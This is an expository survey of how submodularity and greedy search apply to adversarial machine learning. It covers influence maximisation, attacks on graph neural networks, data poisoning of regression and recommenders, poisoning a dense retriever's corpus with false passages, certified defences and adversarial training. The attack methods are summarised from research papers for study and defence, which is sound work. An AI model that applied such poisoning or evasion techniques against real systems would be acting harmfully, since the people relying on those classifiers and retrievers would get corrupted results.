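If Carol's threshold is 0.8, neither of them can persuade her alone. Averaging over all thresholds removes the increase. Kempe and colleagues prove that the expected spread is submodular in every network when thresholds are uniformly random. They also show that if everyone has a known threshold such as 1/2, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any useful share of the best spread unless P = NP.

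They tested greedy search on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the linear threshold model, it reached about 18% more people than choosing those with the most links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The best-connected people often know each other, so they reach much of the same audience. In a cascade model with a 10% chance of success per joint paper, one well-chosen person activated almost a quarter of the network. Additional well-connected people added so little that, beyond 12 people, choosing at random worked better than choosing the best-connected.

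### Misclassified nodes as converted customers

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Changing one user's features can therefore alter the predictions for others. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) considers an attacker who knows the graph but sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions. The attacker chooses a limited number of nodes, none of which may have too many links, and adds the same vector ε to the features of each.

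Ma and colleagues turn this into a threshold model in three steps:

1. They assume that every ReLU unit is active independently and with the same probability. On average, the network's output is then a linear function of the node features.
2. Altering node i then shifts the class scores of node j in proportion to B<sub>ji</sub>, the probability that a random walk from j is at i after as many steps as the network has layers.
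3. The network misclassifies node j when the sum of B<sub>ji</sub> over the altered nodes exceeds a threshold θ<sub>j</sub>. This threshold is the lead of the correct class divided by the rate at which ε reduces that lead.

Misclassified nodes do not convert others as customers do, so influence travels only one step. The third step also works only for nodes that the network initially classifies correctly. If a node starts in the wrong class, ε may push it into the right one, which the threshold model doesn't allow.

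The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, and the problem would be NP-hard even if they did. Ma and colleagues therefore treat the thresholds as random. If F<sub>j</sub>(s) is the probability that θ<sub>j</sub> lies below s, the expected number of misclassified nodes is

h(S) = Σ<sub>j</sub> F<sub>j</sub>(Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> B<sub>ji</sub>).

Each term of h applies F<sub>j</sub> to a sum of non-negative contributions, so, as with the losses discussed earlier, h is submodular if every F<sub>j</sub> is concave for non-negative inputs. Concavity here means that among positive thresholds, larger values are never more likely than smaller ones. The thresholds need not be independent.

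For example, two nodes might each have a weight of 0.25 on node j. If j's threshold is exactly 0.4, its class changes only when both nodes are altered. If the threshold is instead uniform between 0 and 0.4, altering the first node changes j's class with probability 62.5%, and altering the second adds 37.5 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues use two simple distributions, one uniform and one normal. With the uniform distribution, each node contributes its total influence up to a cap. The normal distribution is centred on zero, which would mean that the network misclassifies half the nodes before any attack, but accuracy before the attacks was between 73% and 88% in the experiments. This mismatch adds a constant to h, which doesn't by itself affect the greedy choice, but it shows how rough the model is.

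To test the concavity assumption, Ma and colleagues trained a network 1,000 times and calculated the thresholds of randomly selected nodes. In most cases, larger positive thresholds were less common. But any one trained network has fixed thresholds, so the guarantee applies to the average over possible networks, not to the one under attack. They note that the result for the attacked network would be close to the average in a large graph with independent thresholds, but that neighbouring nodes' predictions are likely to be correlated.

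### What the node attacks achieved

The experiments cover three types of graph network and three standard datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. The table shows the accuracy after each attack when the attacker must avoid roughly the 10% of nodes with the most links. GCN is the type of network used in the theory, and GAT also uses attention. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others, and PageRank scores a node by how often a random walk visits it.

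| How the attacker chooses nodes | Cora, GCN | Citeseer, GCN | Pubmed, GCN | Cora, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 87.7% |
| At random | 77.6% | 69.7% | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| PageRank | 75.7% | 69.5% | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| Number of links | 73.4% | 63.9% | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Betweenness | 72.4% | 65.6% | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| Total influence, no cap | 75.7% | 69.5% | 78.1% | 69.6% |
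| Total influence, corrected for overlap | 70.0% | 60.5% | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Greedy, uniform thresholds | 68.8% | 60.7% | 69.5% | 55.9% |
| Greedy, normal thresholds | 69.1% | 60.5% | 67.5% | 57.1% |

In all 18 combinations of network, dataset and link limit, at least one of the two greedy methods left the network with the lowest accuracy or tied for it. The version with uniform thresholds reduced accuracy by 1.7 to 10.1 percentage points more than choosing by number of links, and by 6.3 to 22.8 points more than PageRank.

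The comparison with uncapped influence is the most informative about diminishing returns. Both methods use the same random-walk weights, but without a cap the objective is modular, so the attacker takes the highest-ranked nodes. Adding the cap lowered accuracy by a further 4.8 to 22.8 points. When the attacker had to avoid the 30% of nodes with the most links, random choice matched or beat the uncapped ranking in all nine cases, so an attacker who ignores overlap can waste much of the budget.

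This does not prove that the true objective is submodular. The overlap-corrected method, an earlier attack that uses informal rules to avoid choosing nodes close together, came within about two points of the greedy version with uniform thresholds in most cases. The attacker also needs to know which features to change. Ma and colleagues found these by training their own 20 networks on the same datasets, so their attack requires similar data but no access to the victim's model.

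Later research has taken other approaches. *GAIM* (2024) estimates each node's influence with a linear substitute for the network, which turns a hard nonlinear problem into a linear programme. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) changes links instead of features and derives its guarantees from bandit algorithms, which learn from the result of each trial. The paper criticises an earlier greedy attack on node features for having no guarantee, and cites evidence that changing five links can do as much damage as changing about 100 node features.

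### Are link-flipping attacks secretly submodular?

The KDD 2020 paper *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* states that earlier attacks that add or remove links have a submodular objective, although their developers did not say so. It describes this objective as a sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix. The three references cited for this claim cover only two attacks, and neither has this objective.

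*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack designed to change the predicted class of one target node. Nettack maximizes the margin of a wrong class over the original class in a simplified two-layer network without activation functions. This objective does not involve eigenvalues.

This objective can have increasing returns. Suppose the attacker controls only node u and can link it to the target and to a third node, w. None of the nodes has any links yet, and only w's features favour the wrong class. Either link alone achieves nothing. With both, information from w reaches the target through u, and the wrong class gains one sixth of the lead it originally had at w. Greedy search would find no benefit in adding either link first.

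*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) attacks DeepWalk, which uses random walks to learn a list of numbers for each node. The attack's objective measures how much information these lists fail to capture. It is the square root of the sum of the squared smallest singular values of a matrix that records how often nodes appear near each other on the walks, not a sum of adjacency eigenvalues. Singular values, like eigenvalues, measure how a matrix stretches vectors, but they are never negative.

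Their search doesn't rely on diminishing returns either. It estimates the effect of each link change separately and picks the highest-scoring changes, as if the effects were additive. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues from time to time didn't help.

Even the objective in the remark is not submodular. Suppose we start with three unlinked nodes and add the three links one by one. The sum of the two smallest eigenvalues goes from 0 to −1, then −1.41, then −2. A link changes the sum by −1 if added first and by −0.41 if added second, so its marginal gain increases. The largest eigenvalue is not submodular either, because a link adds 0.41 to it if added second and 0.59 if added third.

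### Why retraining disrupts diminishing returns

Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack is a poisoning attack, meaning that the victim trains the model on the altered data. The attacker's objective then contains a second optimisation problem:

F(S) = L(θ*(S)), where θ*(S) minimises the training loss on the data after the changes in S.

The attacker chooses a set S of false training examples to maximize L(θ*(S)), where θ*(S) is the model trained with those examples and L measures the damage the attacker wants. Researchers call this a bi-level problem because θ*(S) is itself the solution to an optimization problem. The false examples all affect the same parameters, so the effect of each one depends on all the others.

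Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values. There are ten genuine values, all 0, and an attacker adds false values of 1 to increase the squared error on a genuine value. One false value raises the average to 1/11 and the error to 0.008. A second raises the average to 2/12 and the error to 0.028, so it adds more than twice as much error as the first. Returns keep increasing until false values make up about a third of the data, then begin to diminish. The average itself has diminishing returns throughout, and the early increasing returns come from squaring it.

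Thresholds cause similar problems when the attacker flips training labels. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* studies a method that assigns each unlabeled node a weighted sum of the known labels, so a simple formula gives the predictions after retraining.

The 2019 paper measures the attack by the number of wrong signs, and a sign changes only when enough labels have flipped to push the sum past zero. It calls greedy search "myopic" because a flip that looks poor now may be better in the long run. Its alternative method replaces the sign with a smooth curve and sometimes tries flips other than the current best.

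### Poisoning a regression line

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies a case simple enough to compare greedy search with the best attack. A learned index is a database component that predicts where a key, such as an ID number, stands in a sorted list. The simplest version fits a straight line to the keys and their ranks. The attacker inserts false keys to maximise the mean squared error of the refitted line, which slows searches. Each insertion also raises the rank of every larger key by one.

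Sato and colleagues prove that if inserting a single false key helps the attacker, the best place for it is always directly next to a genuine key. They also show that greedy search is not always optimal for several keys, contrary to an earlier assumption. In their example, the genuine keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the attacker may add two false ones. Greedy search adds 12 and then 10, but the best choice is 37 and 38.

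Their formula for the error shows why:

| False keys | Mean squared error | Increase over no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | – |
| 12 | 0.298 | 0.170 |
| 37 | 0.298 | 0.170 |
| 38 | 0.290 | 0.162 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 | 0.432 |
| 37 and 38 (best) | 0.602 | 0.474 |

Before rounding, 12 is slightly better than 37, so greedy search starts with 12. Adding 38 raises the error by 0.162 on its own but by 0.304 after 37, so the objective is not submodular. The separate gains of 37 and 38 add up to only 70% of their joint gain, so the submodularity ratio γ is at most 0.70. Greedy search still achieves 91% of the best increase in error.

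Across 3,000 cases where Sato and colleagues also computed the best attack, greedy search always reached at least 93.3% of the highest possible error. They also derived an upper limit on the error any attack can cause. In another comparison across 3,000 cases, this limit averaged 1.03 times the error from greedy search and never exceeded 1.25 times. Greedy search therefore reached at least 80% of the highest possible error in each of those cases, whether or not the error has diminishing returns.

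### Guarantees for parts of a poisoning attack

Another way to avoid the bi-level problem is to prove submodularity for only one stage of the attack. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) proves that its measure of a user set's influence is submodular. Greedy search's 63% guarantee therefore applies to the choice of influential users, but not to the damage to the recommendations after retraining.

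In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), which covers models with a convex training loss, the attacker first chooses a target model that behaves as they want, then adds training points that bring the victim's model towards it. The guarantee is that the victim's model converges to the target, so it doesn't depend on how much each point adds to the attacker's original objective. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also avoids a purely discrete search by using projected gradient descent to decide which links to add or remove.

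### False documents and the coverage of queries

An attacker can poison a document collection without the retriever being retrained. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into embeddings and returns the k passages most similar to each query. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) defines the attack as finding a small set of false passages that the retriever returns for as many queries as possible.

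Choosing which false passages to add to a retriever's corpus is a coverage problem if the attacker counts the queries that return at least one of them. Suppose the retriever returns five passages and the fifth-best genuine one has a similarity of 0.80 to a query. A false passage covers the query if its similarity is above 0.80. Other false passages may push it out of the top five, but the query remains covered because they take its place. The number of covered queries is therefore monotone and submodular for any fixed retriever, however complex its neural network.

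Greedy search would have its 63% guarantee if at every step it could find the passage that covers the most new queries. But the ground set contains every possible passage, so finding that passage is itself a hard search over words. If each step found a passage with at least half the best available gain, the same proof would give a guarantee of only 39%.

The original attack, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), creates several passages in parallel, each aimed at a group of similar queries. This should reduce overlap, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply because no step accounts for what the other passages cover.

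The attacker also needs to know which queries to cover. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the original attack assumes access to a complete set of training queries and relies on the passages also working for new queries. A guarantee on the training queries extends to new queries only if the two sets are similar.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) drops this assumption. One version of its attack targets the k most "central" documents in the collection, on the hypothesis that they affect many queries. The social network experiments suggest a possible weakness, because the most central people often reached the same audience. If central documents also answer the same queries, an attacker could affect more queries by estimating the overlap and choosing some less central documents.

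## Submodularity in defence

The inequality behind greedy search also helps defenders. If the attack objective is monotone and submodular, a failed greedy search gives an upper bound on the objective value that any attack with the same budget can reach.

### Certificates from failed attacks

Suppose the target class starts with a probability of 0.10 and greedy search raises it to 0.30. This gain of 0.20 is at least 63.2% of the best possible gain, so the best gain is at most 0.20/0.632, or about 0.32. No attack with the same number of changes can push the probability above 0.42, so none can reach a threshold of 0.50. Such a proof that no permitted attack changes the decision is called a certificate.

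The ceiling depends on what the defender has proved about the classifier:

| What the defender knows | Greedy's guaranteed share | Ceiling on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is submodular | 63.2% | 0.42 |
| The log-odds are submodular | 63.2% | 0.48 |
| Only the target's log-probability is submodular | 63.2% | 0.57 |
| The probability is submodular, with one substitute per word | 50% | 0.50 |
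| The submodularity ratio γ of the probability is at least 0.3 | 25.9% | 0.87 |

Only the first two rows give a certificate that the text is safe. Even in the first row, the certificate holds only if greedy finishes below 0.353. If greedy finishes between 0.353 and 0.50, it fails to fool the classifier, but the text isn't proven safe.

A tighter ceiling comes from the first two steps of the greedy proof. For any set S and a best set O of at most k changes,

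f(O) ≤ f(S) + the sum of the k largest gains f(v | S).

After greedy has reached 0.30, the defender measures each remaining change once. If the ten largest gains add up to 0.05, no attack with ten changes can exceed 0.35. When γ is below 1, the defender divides this sum of gains by γ before adding it to 0.30. With γ = 0.3 the ceiling is 0.47, which is low enough to certify the text, whereas the general factor's ceiling of 0.87 was too high. Greedy already measures these gains at every step, so the defender can calculate a ceiling each time and keep the lowest.

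In the first example of phone masts, the greedy algorithm picks A and C, which cover all six villages. For two masts, the general factor shows only that the best value is at most 6/0.75 = 8. Since mast B would add nothing to A and C, the second formula lowers this bound to 6, so the greedy pair is optimal.

The five-filter text classifier discussed earlier, with one-word windows, shows how this works for a network whose objective is provably submodular. Greedy replaces word 1 with a and scores 3. Given a, the substitute b would add 2, while c and d would add nothing. Adding the best remaining gain for each word to greedy's score gives a ceiling of 5, which is the score of the best attack. The general factor of 1/2 gives a looser ceiling of 6. The calculation counts a and b together although no text can contain both, which is valid because the repaired objective also assigns a value to such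 sets.

This ceiling applies to the target class's raw score, but the decision also depends on the other class's score. If the other class's output weights are also non-negative, the permitted substitutes can never lower its score. A text is then safe if the target's ceiling is below the other class's original score.

A certificate needs a proof of submodularity, or at least a proven lower bound on γ. If two changes work only together, greedy may gain nothing, and both formulas then put the ceiling at the starting score, which makes the certificate false. Estimating γ from sampled sets doesn't solve this, because the estimate can be too high, which makes the ceiling too low. Liu and colleagues found a submodular objective for only one text in 300, so defenders can't assume submodularity for ordinary classifiers.

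A defender could instead train a classifier that meets the conditions of a submodularity proof, with some loss of accuracy. In the KDD 2020 experiments, restricting an LSTM to positive parameters lowered its accuracy by about seven percentage points on one dataset and by almost nothing on the other, but did not guarantee submodularity.

### Training on greedy attacks

Adversarial training doesn't need a certificate. The defender attacks some of the training data, gives the altered examples their correct labels and retrains the classifier. Lei and colleagues attacked a random 20% of their training texts, using their full attack on sentences and words.

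| Classifier and task | Normal accuracy, before | After | Accuracy under attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news | 93.3% | 94.5% | 16.5% | 32.7% |
| LSTM, emails | 99.7% | 99.5% | 31.1% | 50.1% |
| LSTM, reviews | 96.4% | 97.3% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Convolutional, news | 93.1% | 93.8% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Convolutional, emails | 99.1% | 99.2% | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| Convolutional, reviews | 93.6% | 94.9% | 23.1% | 44.4% |

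After retraining, the LSTM's accuracy under attack rose by 16 to 19 percentage points. The convolutional network's rose by 21 points on reviews but only about 5 on the other tasks. Normal accuracy fell in only one case, by 0.2 points. The retrained classifiers still misclassified 46% to 67% of the attacked texts.

Lei and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the retrained classifiers afresh or reused the old altered texts. Reusing them would overstate the improvement, since a real attacker would search for new weak points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of greedy search, because much of the attack's strength comes from paraphrasing whole sentences.

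Liu and colleagues compared training examples from two search methods that used the same lists of synonyms. One was their local search, and the other was a single pass through the words in order of importance. They retrained a classifier of film reviews on each set of examples and attacked it again with both methods. These are the attackers' success rates:

| Attack | Before retraining | After training on single-pass examples | After training on local-search examples |
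|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 82.8% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Local search | 85.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

Examples from local search protected better against both attacks, but only by 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues name BERT as the classifier, although the success rates before retraining exactly match those for the word-level convolutional network in their main results. They ran a similar test on a bidirectional LSTM, adding 553 altered film-review sentences, equal to 8% of its training set. They report that local search generally produced more useful examples there too.

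A stronger search should help adversarial training because the training tries to minimise the worst loss an attacker can cause. If the search finds only a weaker attack, training may fix the wrong weakness. Suppose one change raises a classifier's loss to 0.6, while a pair of changes that work only together raises it to 2.0. Greedy search finds the single change, and training may then reduce the loss from that change to 0.3, but the loss from the pair can stay at 2.0.

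An approximation factor limits this problem. If the loss is non-negative and the search always finds at least a share α of the worst loss, the worst loss is at most the loss found divided by α. A two-class classifier makes an error only when its cross-entropy exceeds 0.69. To rule out every successful attack on an example, training therefore has to bring the loss under greedy attack below 0.44 if α = 0.632, or below 0.35 if α = 0.5.

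### A learner against an attacker who chooses a set

Adibi, Mokhtari and Hassani (2021), in *Minimax Optimization*, treat this kind of training as a game. The learner picks parameters x, the attacker replies with a set S, and the learner wants to minimise the worst loss:

min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>S</sub> f(x, S).

They assume that the loss is convex in x for every fixed S, and monotone and submodular in S for every fixed x. They first consider saddle points, which are pairs of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Finding even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard for every approximation factor.

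The learner can settle for less and look only for parameters whose worst loss is not much higher than necessary. If OPT is the lowest achievable worst loss, a solution with factor α has a worst loss of at most (OPT + ε)/α. Adibi and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor above 1 − 1/e. A simple method reaches this limit when the attacker may choose at most k items:

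1. Given the current attack, move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
2. Build a new attack with greedy search against the new parameters.
3. After many rounds, return a weighted average of all the parameters visited.

The learner's worst loss is then at most 1.58 times the best achievable, plus a small error. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The proof requires smooth losses with bounded gradients, but a variant that takes two gradient steps and two greedy searches per round doesn't need the gradients to be bounded.

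With 1,000 items and 50 choices, a complete greedy search takes about 50,000 evaluations in every round. To reduce this, Adibi and colleagues also analyse an update that removes the least useful item from the current attack and adds the most useful replacement. This takes about 1,050 evaluations, but the guarantee weakens from 1.58 to 2 times the best achievable loss.

These are worst-case factors. Adibi and colleagues tested their algorithms on a synthetic problem with 30 items and attacks of five items, small enough to check all 142,506 possible attacks, and the algorithms converged to the best achievable value. The guarantees cover only monotone objectives. A later paper, *Boosting Gradient Ascent for Continuous DR-submodular Maximization* (2024), extends the analysis to non-monotone objectives by replacing the attacker's set with a list of probabilities, one per item.

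The assumptions do not fully fit adversarial training. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss meets the convexity condition, but the same convexity gives the attacker increasing returns, as in the earlier example with four equal changes. Other convex losses cause the same problem whenever the changes add up inside the classifier, although greedy search still finds the best attack in that case.

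The theory fits better when the attacker chooses which training examples count towards the loss. The total loss is additive over the chosen examples, and it is convex in the parameters if each example's loss is. Adibi and colleagues list related applications, including learning after data deletion and training on hard but varied examples.

Their main experiment reverses the roles. A recommender chooses ten films to suit 200 users, and the attacker makes continuous changes to the users' ratings of 2,000 films. The recommender tries to maximise the average of each user's highest rating among the ten films. This average is submodular in the set of films and convex in the ratings. The reported performance fell from 90 to about 12 under attack.

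Adibi and colleagues say this attacker can manipulate 0.5% of the ratings on average, but their formula allows far more. It limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to 2,000, so with 400,000 ratings the attacker could move every rating by 3.16 stars on a five-star scale. The result is therefore poor evidence that small changes can ruin such a recommender.

### When both sides choose sets

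In *Submodular Minimax Optimization*, Mualem, Elenberg and colleagues (2023) study games in which both players choose sets of items from large collections. One player wants a low score and may choose any set, while the other wants a high score and may face limits. They ask how well a player can do by choosing first if the opponent then makes the best reply.

The answer depends on how the two players' choices interact. A score is jointly submodular if returns diminish over all items together, so that one player's items can never increase the gains from the other's. It is separately submodular if returns diminish for each player while the other's set stays fixed. In the table, α is the factor by which an algorithm can fall short of the maximum score when there is no opponent. It is about 1.58 for a monotone score with a limit on the number of items.

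| Player who commits first | Submodularity | Limit on the maximiser | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Joint | Any for which a factor α is known | Within a factor of about α |
| Maximiser | Separate | None, or at most k items | No finite factor unless BPP = NP |
| Minimiser | Separate | None | Within a factor of about 4 |
| Minimiser | Separate | Any that permits every single item | Within n + 1, for n maximiser items |
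| Minimiser | Joint | Any that permits the empty set | Within a constant times α√m, for m minimiser items |

BPP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

The first row has a short proof. Let g(Y) be the score after the minimiser's best reply to Y. Take two sets Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub> with best replies X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and apply the union-and-intersection form of submodularity to X<sub>1</sub> ∪ Y<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> ∪ Y<sub>2</sub>. Replacing the X sets on the right-hand side with the minimiser's best replies to Y<sub>1</sub> ∪ Y<sub>2</sub> and Y<sub>1</sub> ∩ Y<sub>2</sub> cannot raise that side, so g(Y<sub>1</sub>) + g(Y<sub>2</sub>) ≥ g(Y<sub>1</sub> ∪ Y<sub>2</sub>) + g(Y<sub>1</sub> ∩ Y<sub>2</sub>), which means g is submodular too. An algorithm can compute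 each value of g exactly, since minimising a submodular function without constraints is easy, and then maximise g with a standard method such as greedy search.

To choose the minimiser's set, Mualem and colleagues replace the maximiser's best reply with simpler replies. One algorithm adds up the scores for the empty reply and every one-item reply. This sum is submodular in the minimiser's set, so the algorithm can minimise it exactly. The sum is between 1 and n + 1 times the score after the best reply. When the maximiser can choose any set, averaging the score over random replies gives a better factor of about 4, because a random half of the items has at least a quarter of the best reply's value on average. But the proof requires about 28 million random sets when the minimiser has 2,000 items, the maximiser has 250, and ε = 0.4.

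One of their experiments is an attack on image summaries. A program chooses k of 250 CIFAR-10 images to represent the collection, but an attacker may first add any of 2,000 other images. The summary's score rises with its similarity to all images present, with a small deduction for images in the summary that resemble each other. Each image the attacker leaves out adds a fixed amount to the score, set by a parameter λ. The attacker therefore benefits from adding images that no summary represents well.

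Over 400 runs, both of Mualem and colleagues' algorithms consistently scored lower than three simpler methods. Of those three, choosing images at random often beat the other two, which respond to particular summaries rather than accounting for all of them. The experiment measures only this score, so it doesn't show how much worse a person would find the summaries.

The theory gives little support to these results. Mualem and colleagues state without a full proof that the score is jointly submodular, but this is false for some collections of images. Suppose a summary contains image y, the attacker can add a copy of y, and image u is unrelated to both. The similarity term is the cube root of a sum of cubed similarities. Leaving out the copy lowers this term by 0.26 if the summary is y alone, and by 0.18 if it also contains u. Adding u therefore raises the marginal gain from leaving out the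 copy from −0.26 to −0.18, which violates joint submodularity. The algorithm based on one-item replies needs only separate submodularity, but its factor here is 251.

Adversarial training that alternates between a full attack and full retraining is not guaranteed to reach a stable defence. Retraining a classifier on one batch of attacks is the first round of this process. In Mualem and colleagues' experiments on positioning taxis, each side repeatedly gave its best reply to the other's last choice. The score kept fluctuating over 50 rounds, and even the best round was worse than their own algorithms. Adibi and colleagues' method instead takes small steps and averages the results.

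### One choice against many attacks

A defender often has to prepare for several attacks without knowing which will come. Suppose detector a catches only attack 1 and detector b catches only attack 2. The worst-case value of a set of detectors is 1 if it catches both attacks and 0 otherwise, so each detector alone has a value of 0 and the two together have a value of 1. In this example, the minimum over the attacks has increasing returns even though the number of catches for each attack has diminishing returns.

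This makes the general problem hard even to approximate. Mualem and colleagues show why using the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies every clause. They create two items per variable, one for "true" and one for "false". One function per variable equals 1 if the chosen set contains exactly one of its two items, and one function per clause equals 1 if a chosen item satisfies the clause. All these functions are submodular. The smallest of their values can reach 1 if the formula has a solution and is always 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm with any finite approximation factor could tell these two cases apart, so it would solve an NP-hard problem.

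An attacker who wants one set of changes to fool several classifiers at once faces the same difficulty. Even if each classifier's objective is submodular, the minimum of those objectives may not be, so greedy search loses its guarantee. Using several different classifiers could therefore make the attacker's search harder, but it is only known to be hard in the worst case, and a particular group of classifiers may share an obvious weakness.

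Krause and colleagues introduced the problem of maximising the minimum of submodular functions in 2008. Wilder (2017), in *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure*, recounts that they got around the hardness by letting the defender exceed the limit on the number of items. Their algorithm, SATURATE, works as follows:

1. It guesses a worst-case value c and caps every function at c.
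2. It takes the average of the capped functions. This average is monotone and submodular if the original functions are, and it reaches c only when every function does.
3. It runs greedy search until the average reaches c.
4. If this takes too many items, it lowers c, and otherwise it raises c and tries again.

The earlier bound for reaching a threshold limits how many extra items the greedy algorithm may select. Suppose five detectors are enough to catch 20 known attacks, and no detector catches more than eight of them. The greedy algorithm then needs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72 times as many detectors, so no more than 13. Its selection catches all 20 known attacks but may include up to eight more detectors than the five that were enough.

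A defender who can't exceed the limit can choose at random. If there is room for only one of the two detectors above, any fixed choice misses one attack every time. Choosing between them by coin toss catches each attack with probability 50%. This helps only if the attacker can't see the result of the toss before acting.

Wilder studies such random choices when there are very many possible attacks. In his main example, a defender puts checkpoints on k links of a network, and an attacker picks a path to one of several targets. The defender's score is the target's value if a checkpoint lies on the path and zero otherwise. For each path, this score is submodular, because a second checkpoint on the same path adds nothing. But there can be too many sets of checkpoints, and too many paths, to list.

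Wilder's algorithm stores only one probability per link. It improves these probabilities against the attacker's best path, then converts them into random sets of at most k checkpoints. The result is guaranteed to reach about (1 − 1/e)<sup>2</sup>, or 40%, of the best worst-case average. One factor of 1 − 1/e comes from approximate optimisation and the other from treating the links as independent. A defender who always checks exactly one of two links on a path catches every attacker who takes that path, but checking each link independently with probability 50% catches only 75% of them. With more links, this share falls towards 63%.

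Earlier methods avoided the second loss but had to track every possible attack separately. Wilder reports that his algorithm came close to the best solution in experiments and handled much larger networks than previous methods.

### Selections that an attacker can damage

In other problems, the defender chooses a set of items and the attacker then removes some of them. Phone masts A, B and C from the opening example, which reach four, three and two villages, illustrate the difference.

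| Pair of masts | Villages covered | Villages covered after the worst loss of one mast |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

Masts A and C are the best pair if nothing fails, but A and B are best if an attacker can disable one mast. Overlap looks wasteful in ordinary coverage, but here it provides a backup. It also creates increasing returns, because a single mast is worth nothing when the attacker will disable it. Greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing the first mast.

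The positive result of Mualem and colleagues for jointly submodular scores doesn't apply to this problem because the attacker can remove only a limited number of items, and each removal does less damage when the defender has chosen more. Mualem and colleagues point to two lines of research on deletions. In one, the defender commits to a single set that keeps most of its value after the worst removals. In the other, the defender stores a somewhat larger core set and chooses a new solution from the items that remain. This second approach is easier if the defender has time to respond.

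Mualem and colleagues also use their theory to choose examples for a language model's prompt. The model must record what a user has asked for in a conversation, such as a hotel's area and price. The record so far may contain errors, so the prompt should also work for slightly altered versions of the input. They create these by changing up to two entries in the record and dropping up to 15% of the words or word pieces in the latest message. Their algorithm then picks five or ten examples that score well in the worst case.

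The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.487 to 0.502 for GPT-Neo-Large and from 0.893 to 0.899 for Codex, compared with choosing the examples most similar to the input. For GPT-Neo-Small, it fell from 0.325 to 0.302. The robust objective differed by no more than 0.006 between the two methods for each model, so it can hardly explain changes in F1 of this size. The alterations were random, and an attacker looking for the most harmful ones might have caused more errors.

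Attacking every training example is slow, so Lei and colleagues attacked a random 20%. A defender could instead select a representative subset with a facility-location function, which adds up every example's similarity to the closest selected one. Greedy search is guaranteed to find a subset that scores at least 63% as high as the best subset of the same size. The selection would also tend to leave out isolated poisoned examples. If 100 genuine images have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, selecting the first of them adds about 80 to the total, while a single poisoned image that resembles nothing else adds only 1.

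But an attacker who knows the selection rule can exploit it. One hundred copies of the false image would make it worth 100, and the greedy algorithm would then select it before any genuine image. The 63% guarantee still holds, because the algorithm represents the poisoned collection well. To keep the false image out, the defender would have to remove duplicates first or limit how much any one group of similar images can contribute.
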